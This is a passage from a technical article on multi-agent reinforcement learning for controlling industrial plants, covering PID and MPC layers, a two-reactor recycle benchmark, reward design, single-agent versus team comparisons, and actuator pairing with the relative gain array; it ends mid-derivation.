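# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for controlling large industrial plants: training cost and operational reliability

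## How a large plant is controlled and what a learning controller is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers by trial and error in a shared environment, so that each can later run its own part of it. In a chemical plant, refinery or power station, each section has its own learned controller, called an *agent*. An agent reads some of the plant's measurements and sets some of its valves or set-points, which are the target values that lower-level controllers try to hold. All the agents on one plant form a *team*. Training happens almost entirely in a simulator and can take a lot of computation. The trained agents then have to work within the plant's existing control system, which limits which variables they can move and how quickly they can usefully move them.

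### The layers of control

A large plant has thousands of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels to keep within limits. Seborg, in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, puts the number of feedback loops at several thousand, adjusting about as many valves and pumps. A single controller for the whole plant is not feasible, so engineers divide the work by place, giving each unit its own controllers, and by speed, stacking controllers in layers so that the output of one layer is the set-point of the layer below.

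At the bottom are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, each of which corrects one measurement with one actuator. The controller computes the error $e(t)$, which is the set-point minus the measurement, and moves the actuator to

$$u(t) = \bar{u} + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right]$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the actuator's resting value. The first term in the bracket responds to the present error, the integral removes a persistent offset, and the derivative responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants for each loop. PID loops act within seconds, and some run several times a second. Seborg estimated in the early 2000s that 85–95% of feedback loops in the process industries were PID or PI, which omits the derivative.

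The next layer coordinates several loops and typically acts over minutes. Engineers can build it from standard additions to PID, such as selectors that switch control from one variable to another when a limit is near, or use model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the plant to predict how the measurements will respond over some period ahead. It computes the sequence of moves that keeps the predictions closest to target without breaking a limit, makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Seborg reports that large applications handle up to 40 controlled variables and 20 manipulated ones. MPC is common in refining and petrochemicals. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reports that the additions to PID remain the main tool elsewhere.

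Some plants have a further layer that recalculates the most profitable operating point. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts the time between recalculations at hours to a few days, and describes learned components that could take over this layer or the MPC beneath it. In most plants, operators and process engineers choose the operating point themselves, without automatic optimisation. Operators watch the process on displays, change set-points and can switch a loop to manual, so they work at the pace of whichever layer they are replacing. *Supervisory control*, a lecture from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes manual control as still common.

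Most of this runs on a distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers and field controllers that people use to operate the plant. A central server sends set-points to the field controllers and collects their data, and each field controller controls its own small group of loops. The US standards institute NIST notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that this modular arrangement reduces the effect of a single fault.

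Interlocks are separate from the control layers. An interlock is a fixed automatic action, such as closing a valve, triggered when a measurement crosses a limit, and it must always be ready to act. In the simulated plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), for example, PI controllers act every 36 seconds, and the interlocks halt the plant if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, whatever the controllers are doing. Plants with serious hazards have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. This system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that their failure does not disable it.

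Any agent added to the control hierarchy has to account for the speeds of the neighbouring layers. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the upper layer should respond at least four times more slowly than the lower one, and preferably ten times. After four time constants a simple loop has completed about 98% of a change, so the process has settled by the time the upper layer moves again. At a ratio of three or less, the two layers start to interact and control gets worse. An agent that sends set-points to PID loops with a time constant of one minute should therefore aim to respond over four to ten minutes. An agent can also bypass the loops and move the valves directly. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a third option, in which the agent keeps the loops and adjusts both their set-points and their tuning constants.

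### Two reactors, a separator and a recycle

One small plant serves as the example throughout. Yao, Han and Yin (2024) tested a team of three agents on it in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, and process control researchers had already used it as a benchmark. Feed containing a reactant A enters a first stirred tank, where A turns into the desired product B, and B in turn degrades into a by-product C. The contents flow to a second tank, which also receives fresh A, and then to a separator. The separator returns part of the material, relatively rich in unreacted A, to the first tank.

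Nine numbers describe the plant's condition: the mass fractions of A and B and the temperature in each of the three vessels. Each vessel has a heating jacket, and the controllers can change only the three heat inputs $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$.

Temperature is the main difficulty. Yao and colleagues list one steady state in which the separator is at 445 K and contains 75% B, and another in which it is at 532 K and contains 29% B, almost no A and, by subtraction, about 70% C. The hotter plant has used up its reactant, A, and turned most of its product, B, into unwanted C.

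The recycle makes the temperatures depend on one another. For the first reactor the model has

$$V_1\,\frac{dT_1}{dt} = F_{10}\,(T_{10}-T_1) + F_r\,(T_3-T_1) + \text{(heat of reaction)} + \frac{Q_1}{\rho c_p}$$

where $F_{10}$ and $T_{10}$ are the flow and temperature of the feed, $F_r$ is the recycle flow, $V_1$ the tank's volume, $\rho$ the density and $c_p$ the heat capacity. The second term carries the separator's temperature $T_3$ straight into the first reactor.

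Suppose the separator's controller adds heat. $T_3$ rises, the recycle stream gets hotter, and $T_1$ rises too. Reaction rates grow exponentially with temperature, so more A becomes B and more B becomes C. The second reactor receives hotter material with a different composition and passes it on to the separator, where $T_3$ rises again. Meanwhile, the first reactor's controller, which has changed nothing, cuts $Q_1$ because its tank is too hot. The cooling then travels downstream, and the separator's controller adds more heat. Each controller responds sensibly to its own measurements, but together they can keep the plant oscillating.

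In the model, $Q_3$ appears only in the equation for $T_3$, and $T_3$ appears in none of the equations for the separator's composition. The separator's controller can therefore influence the purity of its own product only through the reactors, by way of the recycle. Heating a real separator would also directly change what boils off, so the benchmark exaggerates the separator's dependence on the reactors, but this is useful for studying how units affect each other.

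### One agent learning to run one unit

To begin with, a single agent controls the separator while the reactors stay under fixed control. At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent reads its measurements, which are the fractions of A and B and the temperature. Its *policy*, the rule that turns measurements into actions and usually a neural network, then sets $Q_3$. The simulator advances the plant by one time step, 18 seconds in the work of Yao and colleagues, and returns new measurements and a *reward*, a number computed from how the plant behaved. Each *episode* lasts 500 steps, or two and a half hours of plant time, after which the simulator restarts from a new random condition. A learning algorithm uses the recorded measurements, actions and rewards to adjust the network so that actions that led to higher total reward become more likely.

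The network's settings are random at the start, and so in effect are its actions, which is the main reason for training it in a simulator. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, argue that learning from scratch on a real plant would need a prohibitive amount of data, and that training first on a process model also keeps early violations of safety limits away from the equipment. Yao and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 episodes, or 20,000 hours of operation. On a real plant that would take more than two years, with poor control at first and gradual improvement. The drawback of a simulator is that the agent learns whatever errors the model contains.

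The reward is where the engineer states what the plant is for. Yao and colleagues used the simplest kind, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the vessel's condition and a target condition. A working plant would more likely want something closer to its economics. Skogestad, in *Plantwide process control*, writes operating cost as the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products. He adds that a valuable product should normally sit exactly at its purity specification, since extra purity costs energy and gives product away. One plausible reward for the separator, with illustrative limits and weights, is

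$$r_t = -w_q\,\frac{\max(0,\;0.70 - x_{B3})}{0.01} \;-\; w_e\,\frac{Q_3}{Q_3^{\max}} \;-\; w_v\,\max(0,\;T_3 - 480)$$

where $x_{B3}$ is the fraction of B in the separator, $T_3$ is in kelvin, and $Q_3^{\max}$ is the largest heat input that the jacket allows, 4.87 million kJ/h in the benchmark. The first term charges for each percentage point by which the product falls short of 70% B and gives no credit for exceeding it. The second charges for energy. The third charges for every degree above a temperature limit.

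With $w_q = 1$, $w_e = 0.5$ and $w_v = 5$, the reward at another of the benchmark's steady states is −0.39. The product there contains 70.35% B, $T_3$ is 470.7 K and $Q_3$ is 3.82 million kJ/h, so only the energy term counts. If the agent cut the heat to half the maximum and purity held, the reward would improve to −0.25. If purity then slid to 69.5%, the reward would fall to −0.75, lower than before the cut. Exceeding the temperature limit by three degrees would subtract 15 from the reward, far more than the agent could recover elsewhere in several steps.

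Pan and colleagues note that engineers usually choose penalty weights by rule of thumb and that the choice affects how good the final policy is. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so a policy can have a good average reward and still occasionally cross a limit. For that reason, plants add a safety filter, which is software that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit.

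The agent's aim is the largest sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Yao and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95. At 18 seconds a step, a consequence half an hour away is 100 steps ahead, so it carries a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If a disturbance takes longer than half an hour to return through the recycle, its returning effect adds almost nothing to the discounted reward the agent is trained to maximise.

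### Several agents on one plant

With an agent on each vessel, the separator's next temperature depends partly on $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which the separator's agent does not set or observe. The plant as a whole is still a Markov process, meaning that its next condition depends only on its present condition, the three actions and chance. Yao and colleagues point out that a single vessel taken alone is not a Markov process. The other agents also change their behaviour as they learn, so the plant seems to change from one agent's point of view, which is called non-stationarity.

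The standard formal description of the problem is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action from its own information, and "partially observable" means that this information may not show the plant's full condition. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine components, which the table below lists in order. The definition uses finite sets for simplicity but extends to continuous quantities such as temperatures. Each symbol has a counterpart in the example.

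| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The agents | Three: first reactor, second reactor, separator |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | The possible true states, with a starting distribution $b_0$ | The nine fractions and temperatures; in training, each starts within 20% of a nominal value |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | The values of $Q_i$ between its lower and upper bounds; a joint action is $\mathbf{a} = (Q_1, Q_2, Q_3)$ |
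| $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | The probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | The nine differential equations run forward 18 seconds, with random disturbances |
| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | One reward for the whole team | For instance, the sum of a reward for each vessel |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The observations that agent $i$ can receive | The two fractions and the temperature in vessel $i$ |
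| $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ | The probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$ | Exact readings in the simulator; sensor noise and analyser error on a real plant |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | The number of steps | 500 |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 0.95 |

Amato notes that most work uses either a finite horizon or a discount; the example has both.

Agent $i$ chooses its action from its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i$ maps that history to an action, and the three policies together form the joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3 \rangle$. The team's task is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward,

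$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right], \qquad a_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t})$$

Past readings matter because a single reading can be ambiguous. If $T_3$ has risen for five minutes while $Q_3$ stayed constant, the separator's agent has evidence that something upstream is hotter, which it could not get from the latest temperature alone. According to Amato, policies that use only the latest observation do well in some simpler problems but can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Yao and colleagues' agents use only the latest readings, and their simulator supplies exact compositions at every step. On a real plant, an analyser may take 15 minutes to return a composition, and the laboratory may measure some qualities only one to three times a day, so memory is likely to be more useful there than the benchmark suggests.

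The problem is cooperative because all the agents share the single reward $R$. If the separator's agent earned only the separator reward above, it would have reason to avoid upsetting the first reactor only to the extent that the upset lowered its own reward. When agents have separate rewards, as the two agents on a sorting and pressing line do in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), what is best for each agent may not be best for the plant. Such problems belong to a wider class called partially observable stochastic games.

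Finding the best joint policy is very hard in the worst case. In a smaller version of the example, each agent has two observations (hot, cold), two actions (more heat, less heat) and five steps, or 90 seconds of operation. Each agent then has 31 possible observation histories to plan for, which gives 2³¹ policies, about two billion. The three agents together have 2⁹³ joint policies, roughly 10²⁸. Practical methods improve the policies gradually from sampled experience instead of searching through all of them, with no general guarantee of finding the best joint policy.

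The difficulty falls sharply if every agent can see the full state. Training can then treat the plant as one problem with one joint action, and each agent carries out its own part of that action. This is possible in many plants because, as Skogestad observes, the information about all the process variables is usually already in one place.

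## Deciding whether a plant needs several learning controllers

An engineer can improve control of a plant in three broad ways: refine the existing PID and MPC, train one agent for the whole plant, or train a team of agents. A learned controller needs a simulator, a training budget and protection against unsafe actions, and agents in a team can also disrupt one another's control. Replacing PID and MPC with a single agent therefore needs justification, and using a team needs further justification. Published comparisons give fair support to learning where the existing control is crude or MPC is impractical, but much weaker support to choosing a team over a single agent.

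### Learning compared with PID and MPC

Learned controllers have the most to offer on units that behave very differently at different operating points. An engineer tunes a PID loop around one condition, and the same constants can be too aggressive or too slow at another. In the two-reactor plant, for example, a given change in heat input has a larger effect when the tank is hot. MPC with a nonlinear model can account for this, but *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* notes that the optimisation often becomes intractable when the model includes partial differential equations, several phases or the start-up of different units. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) adds that discrete settings and uncertainty also make MPC harder to apply. An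 agent does most of its computation during training, and in service it only has to evaluate a neural network.

Building models for batch processes is also slow and costly, according to Bloor and colleagues, who contrast it with learning from interaction alone. That contrast overstates the advantage of learning when the interaction takes place in a simulator, because somebody has to build the simulator. The saving comes from the looser requirements on it. Willems, Steckelmacher and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network* that a training simulator can be approximate and need not be differentiable, whereas the optimisers inside MPC usually rely on derivatives.

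Willems and colleagues ran their own test on a small simulated cooling network with three chillers. The controller has to keep 1.5 litres of water at or below 25 °C, using as little energy and as few chiller starts as possible, while a heater follows a demand that the controller cannot see in advance. They trained one agent on 100 ten-minute demand profiles and tested it on 30 others. It beat rule-based control and performed about as well as an MPC controller that had a model and demand forecasts. The agent read only recent temperature changes, recent chiller settings and a running average of the temperature, so it had learned to anticipate demand from the recent past. The ten-minute cycle stands in for industrial cycles of a day or two, and the simulator treats the whole network as having one temperature. The result is therefore fair evidence that an agent can anticipate demand, but only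 weak evidence that it can handle the dynamics of a real plant.

Frequent manual adjustment suggests that existing control loops do not cover a unit well. For its learning controller, the Japanese company ENEOS Materials chose a distillation column whose valves operators had been adjusting by hand. But a sticking valve, a faulty sensor or a badly tuned loop can also lead to frequent manual adjustment, and none of these problems requires a learning controller.

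The main argument for keeping MPC is that it handles limits explicitly. An engineer can impose the separator's 480 K limit on every predicted trajectory, whereas the example reward only penalizes the agent for exceeding it. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the MPC guarantee as relative to a particular model, so a poor model weakens it. Reinforcement learning has constrained versions, but Bloor and colleagues note that these typically satisfy limits only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems.

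According to Bloor and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning also lacks the stability guarantee and offset-free tracking that process engineers expect. Offset-free tracking means that the measurement eventually settles exactly on its set-point. Unless the designer adds an equivalent of PID's integral term, an agent can stay slightly off target indefinitely.

According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce or expensive and the model suits the optimiser, and reinforcement learning where they can generate plenty of training data. A plant with little variation in its recorded data and no fast simulator is therefore better suited to MPC, however nonlinear it is.

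Some designs use learning but leave a conventional controller, which engineers already understand, in charge of the valves. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu and Hernandez (2026) had an agent find good operating parameters on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated test problem, and then passed them to a tuned PID controller. They report that the combination matched the best agent's performance and efficiency while keeping the reliability of PID. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which an agent chooses an economic schedule and an MPC controller below it enforces the limits.

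### The scaling argument for a team

The usual argument for several agents rests on the number of possible actions. Consider ten valves with five settings each. Methods such as deep Q-learning estimate a value for every available action and pick the highest, and a single agent of this kind has to treat each combination of settings as one action. It needs

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

outputs. Ten agents with one valve each need five outputs apiece, or 50 in total. If the last hidden layer of the network has 64 neurons, the single agent has 625 million connections between that layer and its outputs, and the ten agents together have 3,200. A training run of 2.5 million steps could not try every combination even once.

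*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) shows the same growth on a small scale. Its systems have four components with three possible actions each, so a single agent that estimates a value for every combination of actions has 81 outputs, while an agent for one component has three.

Two design choices weaken the argument for using several agents. One is to give a single agent a separate group of outputs for each valve. The agent then has 50 outputs, as many as the team has, and still sees every measurement. Bhustali and colleagues tested such a design, with 12 outputs in place of 81. This design cannot assess combinations of valve settings directly, because the network chooses each valve's setting separately.

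The other choice is a continuous-action method, in which the network outputs each setting directly. Ten valves then need ten outputs, or twenty if the network also outputs how widely to explore around each setting. The number of outputs grows in proportion to the number of valves, and the settings are no longer limited to five coarse steps. This method can also control on/off equipment. Willems and colleagues use one number between −1 and 1 for each chiller. Below −0.5 the chiller is off, from −0.5 to 0 it runs at minimum power, and above 0 the number sets the power between minimum and maximum. *Deep reinforcement learning control architectures for industrial multi-energy systems* (Franzoso, Fambri and Badami, 2026) uses a similar mapping, with a single agent that runs a gas engine, three microturbines and an afterburner through five outputs.

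Large plants remain hard for one agent to control for other reasons. Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column alone may have hundreds of state variables, and they see this growth as a reason for distributed control. When ten valves move at once, the agent also has to work out which move changed the reward. Franzoso and colleagues discuss this *credit assignment problem* and argue that it gets worse when several agents share one reward, so splitting the plant does not remove it. Smaller agents can take less computation to train, but the number of outputs does not explode in a plant where the agents would set continuous values such as valve positions and temperatures. The scaling argument for several agents is stronger where most decisions are discrete, such as which of several tanks to empty into which of several presses.

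### Comparisons of one agent with several

*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) tested a problem of that kind in a simulated recycling line, where a machine sorts mixed material into five containers and two presses turn the contents into bales. The sorting agent has two actions. The pressing agent has 11: do nothing, or send one of the five containers to one of the two presses. A single agent controlling both sorting and pressing has 2 × 11 = 22 actions. All the agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with small networks and 100,000 training steps each. The sorting agent trained first, and the pressing agent then trained with that agent already in place.

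Many pressing actions are impossible at a given moment, for instance because the press is busy. In one version of the experiment, the simulator ignored such actions and the agent wasted a step. In the other, *action masking* removed them from the agent's choices. Without masking, every learned controller had a strongly negative total reward, and the pair of agents did best among them. With masking, all of them improved greatly, and the single agent scored slightly higher than the pair. In both versions, a fixed rule beat every learned controller by boosting whichever material is most common on the belt and pressing the fullest container as soon as a press is free.

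Masking thus made more difference than the number of agents. The experiment is weaker evidence about small differences, since each controller was trained with only one seed. The pair also trained for 200,000 steps in total, compared with 100,000 for the single agent. The researchers suggest that 100,000 steps may be too few and that the rule may suit this simulator unusually well.

Franzoso and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Torino, used hourly data from April 2023 to March 2024 from a frozen-food factory that needs electricity, steam, hot water and chilled water. They fitted simple models to measurements of its equipment, trained on the even weeks and tested on the odd ones. One design gave a single agent all five controllable devices. Another gave the 4.3 MW gas engine to one agent and the microturbines and afterburner to a second, and trained both at once on the same reward. A hierarchical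 design kept this division but let the second agent read the engine agent's action before choosing its own. They compared the designs with an optimisation that had perfect knowledge of demand and prices, which no real controller could match.

| Controller | Annual operating cost | Excess over the optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | €4.63 million | 7.9% |
| Two independent agents | €4.34 million | 1.2% |
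| One agent | €4.32 million | 0.7% |
| Two agents, hierarchical | €4.31 million | 0.5% |
| Optimisation with perfect knowledge | €4.29 million | – |

All three learned designs saved about €300,000 a year, and the best and worst differed by €30,000. They ranked in the same order on the test weeks. The main results give one cost per design, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the €10,000 difference between the single agent and the hierarchical pair could easily be chance. The saving over the existing rules also depends on how simple those rules were. Staff ran the engine at full power on weekdays, at 70% on weekday nights and not at all at weekends, regardless of the output of the factory's solar panels. Better rules might have captured part of the saving.

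The designs differed more when energy prices changed. Franzoso and colleagues tested the agents at other gas and electricity prices without retraining them. Near the prices seen in training, every design's costs were generally within 1.5% of the optimum. Where gas was cheap enough relative to electricity that the plant should follow its steam demand, the hierarchical pair mostly stayed within 3–5%, while the single agent's error reached about 10% in the worst cases. At extreme prices every design failed, with errors above 30% in one region and up to 90% in another. These results favour the hierarchical pair in one range of prices, but the models work in hourly steps and leave out faults and fast changes. The results also concern only the choice of operating point, a level of control well above the valve loops.

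The hierarchical pair did better than the independent one after a small change in what one agent could see. Pálvölgyi and Viharos (2026) studied the effect of information more directly in *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Production Environments*. In their toy problem, two entities take turns moving towards random targets, each in its own three-dimensional grid. Either each entity had its own agent, or a single agent controlled both, using their combined readings and a flag showing whose turn it was. The researchers varied how many of the three dimensions the two entities shared.

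With no overlap, separate agents learned considerably faster than the single agent, which needed about 60 training iterations to approach its final level. With complete overlap, the single agent learned faster than the separate agents and approached its final level after about 30 iterations. Every version eventually approached the best possible score of about 65, so the degree of overlap changed the training time but hardly affected the final quality. Pálvölgyi and Viharos also trained a single agent on a realistic production problem with almost complete overlap. It learned at a similar pace, but they show no results for separate agents on that problem.

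The two entities in the toy problem cannot affect each other, but plant units connected by a recycle stream do. The study also used different software libraries for the single agent and the team, which could account for some of the difference in speed. It is still plausible that separate agents in a plant have less to learn when each would read mostly different instruments, and that a single agent avoids repeated learning when every agent would need nearly all the same readings.

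*To Centralize or Decentralize?*, by Agrawal, Won and colleagues, compared training time and fault tolerance on a simulated shop floor where mobile robots carry material between machines. In the decentralised version, the robots shared one policy, and each acted on its own readings and a few messages from the others. In the centralised version, one agent received all the robots' readings and chose their joint action. The decentralised policy was clearly better after about five hours of training, but both performed well after about ten. The centralised agent learned more steadily, and its results varied less with the robots' starting positions.

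The researchers then varied machine processing times by up to 30%, jammed one machine and disabled one robot. Both versions completed fewer jobs, and the number fell more for the well-trained centralised agent. The multi-agent version's smaller drop may not carry over to a plant. The robots are interchangeable, so one can take over another's deliveries, but a reactor's agent cannot heat the separator when the separator's heater fails.

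### The price of decentralisation

None of these comparisons shows how much a team loses against the best possible central controller, except where that optimum is known. Bhustali and colleagues chose systems small enough to calculate it approximately. They define the price of decentralisation as

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost under the decentralised policy and $C^*$ is the expected cost under the best centralised one.

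The task is to maintain four components, each of which can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed and deteriorates at random. Each component has its own agent, which at every step does nothing, inspects the component or repairs it. Inspections are imperfect, so the agent relies on probabilities of damage, which it updates using a known model of deterioration. Repairs and inspections cost money, any intervention adds a fixed call-out charge, and the agents share the expected cost of a system failure.

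The researchers varied how many components must work for the system to work. In a *series* system all four must work, while in a *parallel* system one is enough. They trained nine algorithms ten times each and reported each one's best result. Two of the algorithms are single agents that choose a joint action for all four components. The other seven choose each component's action separately, although one of them still sees information about all four. The researchers compared the algorithms with an inspection-and-repair heuristic, tuning its inspection interval, number of inspections and repair threshold by exhaustive search.

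| Components that must work | Mean loss, seven algorithms with separate actions | Best team acting on local information | Best single agent | Tuned heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 0.3% | about 0% | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 18.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 15.0% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 39.2% |

The figures are extra cost relative to the near-optimal central policy, calculated from the costs that Bhustali and colleagues published. The loss from decentralisation is negligible in the series system and grows with every spare component. In the parallel system, the smallest loss among the teams was 6.3%, with IACC-PS, an algorithm that trains with shared information and then acts locally. With three of four components required, the best team did better than the best single agent, because the single agent's learned policy also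 had errors.

Redundancy hurts because the right action for one agent depends on what the others do. Suppose two components in a parallel system have both failed. Repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 240. The best decision is to repair only the cheaper component, at a cost of 30. Now let each agent learn its own value for repairing, with the team's value taken as the sum of the two. If the other agent does nothing, repairing saves the failure cost $c_f$ for a repair cost $c_i$. If the other agent repairs, a second repair just wastes $c_i$. Averaged over the two cases, the gain from repairing is

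$$\frac{(c_f - c_i) + (-c_i)}{2} = \frac{c_f}{2} - c_i$$

which is 70 for one agent and 90 for the other. Both are positive, so both agents repair, and the team pays 80. In a series system the same preference is correct, since both components have to work. Bhustali and colleagues prove this result for two common methods that build a team's value from individual ones. Other methods avoid that particular error but still lost performance as redundancy increased. The algorithm that saw all four components and chose their actions separately lost 6.8% in the parallel system, so extra information did not solve the problem by itself.

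The teams still beat the tuned heuristic comfortably. In the parallel system the heuristic cost 70.19, the best team 53.58 and the near-optimal policy 50.41. Of the 60 runs by teams acting on local information, 58 beat the heuristic, but the other two cost about 222, more than three times as much as the heuristic. An engineer who trains once and installs the result takes that risk, which the best-of-ten figures don't show.

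The study's percentages should not go into a business case for valve control, because they concern maintenance planning for two to four components with three discrete actions each. Those components deteriorate independently and affect one another only through shared costs, whereas heat and material pass between the units of a process plant. The central optimum is also approximate, since the solver reached its 48-hour limit before its upper and lower bounds met. Bhustali and colleagues cite work on systems of up to 100 components, but that work compared teams only with heuristics, so how far teams fall short of the central optimum at that size remains unknown.

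The pattern may transfer to process plants better than the numbers do. "Series" here means that every component has to work, whatever order material flows through them. In a process plant, the closest equivalent of a spare component is equipment that can do another unit's job, such as several boilers on one steam main. The frozen-food factory fits the pattern, because its engine and microturbines both make electricity and steam, and its independent agents did worst. Letting one agent see the other's choice closed most of the gap. The two reactors in the running example also overlap, since both turn A into B and extra heat in one can partly replace heat in the other. Two agents there could both add heat to correct the same shortfall of B, and so turn more B into the by-product C.

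### A decision procedure

The evidence supports working through the options in order of complexity and stopping at the first one that does the job.

1. **Estimate what better control could save.** Run an optimisation over past data with full hindsight, as Franzoso and colleagues did, and compare its cost with the actual one. At their factory the difference was €340,000 a year, which is the most that any controller could have saved with the same equipment. If the difference is small, keep the existing control.

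2. **Improve the existing control.** Repair sticking valves and faulty sensors, retune the loops, and write better rules. A simple rule beat every agent on the sorting line. The improved version, not the original, is the baseline for any learned controller.

3. **Try MPC if a suitable model is affordable.** The optimiser has to finish within the control interval. Prefer MPC especially where the plant earns most when it runs close to a limit.

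4. **Check the simulator before considering learning.** It must run much faster than the plant and reproduce the behaviour that makes the unit difficult. If it does, start with an agent that tunes loops or proposes set-points, and leave the lower layers in place.

5. **Train a single agent before a team.** Use continuous outputs for valves and set-points and a separate group of outputs for each discrete choice, and mask impossible actions.

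6. **Move to a team only for a specific reason.** Good reasons include sections that must keep running when the link between them fails, sections with mostly separate instruments, and a single agent that cannot learn within the available budget. A large number of valves is not enough.

7. **Look for units that can replace one another.** Put them under the same agent where possible. Otherwise, let one agent read the other's action before it chooses its own.

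8. **Compare the candidates on conditions left out of training.** Train each design with several seeds and include the improved baseline. If two designs differ by less than their own runs do, choose the simpler one.

For the two-reactor plant, the procedure probably ends at step 3. The plant has nine equations and three heat inputs, which is a small problem for nonlinear MPC. If the engineer chose learning anyway, one agent could read all nine values and set all three inputs. A team of agents would become reasonable if the separator had its own control room and had to keep running without data from the reactors.

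## Dividing the plant among the controllers

Suppose a team of agents controls the two-reactor plant because its separator has a separate control room. The engineer must then decide which heat inputs each agent sets, which measurements it reads, what reward it receives in training, and whether the agents exchange information. The engineer can use a linear model of the plant to settle much of the division of heat inputs before training begins. The other decisions depend heavily on the recycle stream.

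### Which actuators each agent sets

An agent has an easier task when the effect of its actions does not depend on what the other controllers are doing. The *relative gain array* (RGA), which Bristol introduced in 1966, tests this for every pairing of an actuator with a measurement. The textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* defines each entry as a ratio of two gains, where a gain is the change in measurement $y_i$ per unit change in actuator $u_j$:

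$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\text{gain with the other actuators held still}}{\text{gain with the other measurements held on target}}$$

An entry of 1 means that the other controllers make no difference to this pairing. Between 0 and 1 they amplify the actuator's effect, and above 1 they counteract it. If the entry is negative they reverse it, so that opening a valve lowers a measurement that it would otherwise raise. Every row and column sums to 1, so in a two-by-two system one entry fixes the rest:

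$$\lambda_{11} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

One of the textbook's examples is a soft-drink blender. It mixes a sugar stream $u_1$ with a water stream $u_2$ to make 2 kg/s of drink ($y_1$) containing 20% sugar ($y_2$). Near that operating point the gains are

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.4 & -0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{11} = \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1 \times 0.4}{1 \times (-0.1)}} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

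The entry for the opposite pairing, with water controlling the total flow, is therefore 0.8.

The flow controller should adjust the water and the sweetness controller should adjust the sugar, because the sweetness controller then disturbs the flow less. In a drink that is 20% sugar, if the flow controller adds 0.1 kg/s of sugar, the sweetness controller adds 0.4 kg/s of water to keep the concentration constant. The total flow then rises by 0.5 kg/s, five times as much as it would without the second controller. If the flow controller adds 0.1 kg/s of water instead, the sweetness controller adds only 0.025 kg/s of sugar, and the flow rises by 0.125 kg/s.

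The textbook recommends pairings whose entries are close to 1 at the speed at which the loop will work, and advises against those with negative entries at steady state. The array changes with speed. In a large pressurised vessel that separates oil from gas, the liquid valve is the better choice for controlling the liquid level according to the steady-state array. For changes with a period of about ten minutes, the entry for that pairing falls to about 0.25, and the reverse pairing looks better at 0.75. An engineer should therefore compute the array at the speed at which the agents will act.

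Negative entries are dangerous because the plant's stability then depends on every loop staying in service. An engineer can tune such loops one at a time and get a stable plant that may become unstable when one controller drops out or its valve reaches a limit. A team of agents carries the same risk, and if all the agents are active throughout training, their scores will not show that the plant becomes unstable when an operator switches one of them to manual.

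The recycle in the example plant raises the RGA in a way that a simplified heat balance can show. Merge the two reactors into one, ignore the heat of reaction, and let $F$ be the feed flow, $R$ the recycle flow and $T_0$ the feed temperature. With the heat inputs $q_1$ and $q_3$ divided by $\rho c_p$, the steady temperatures of the reactor and the separator are

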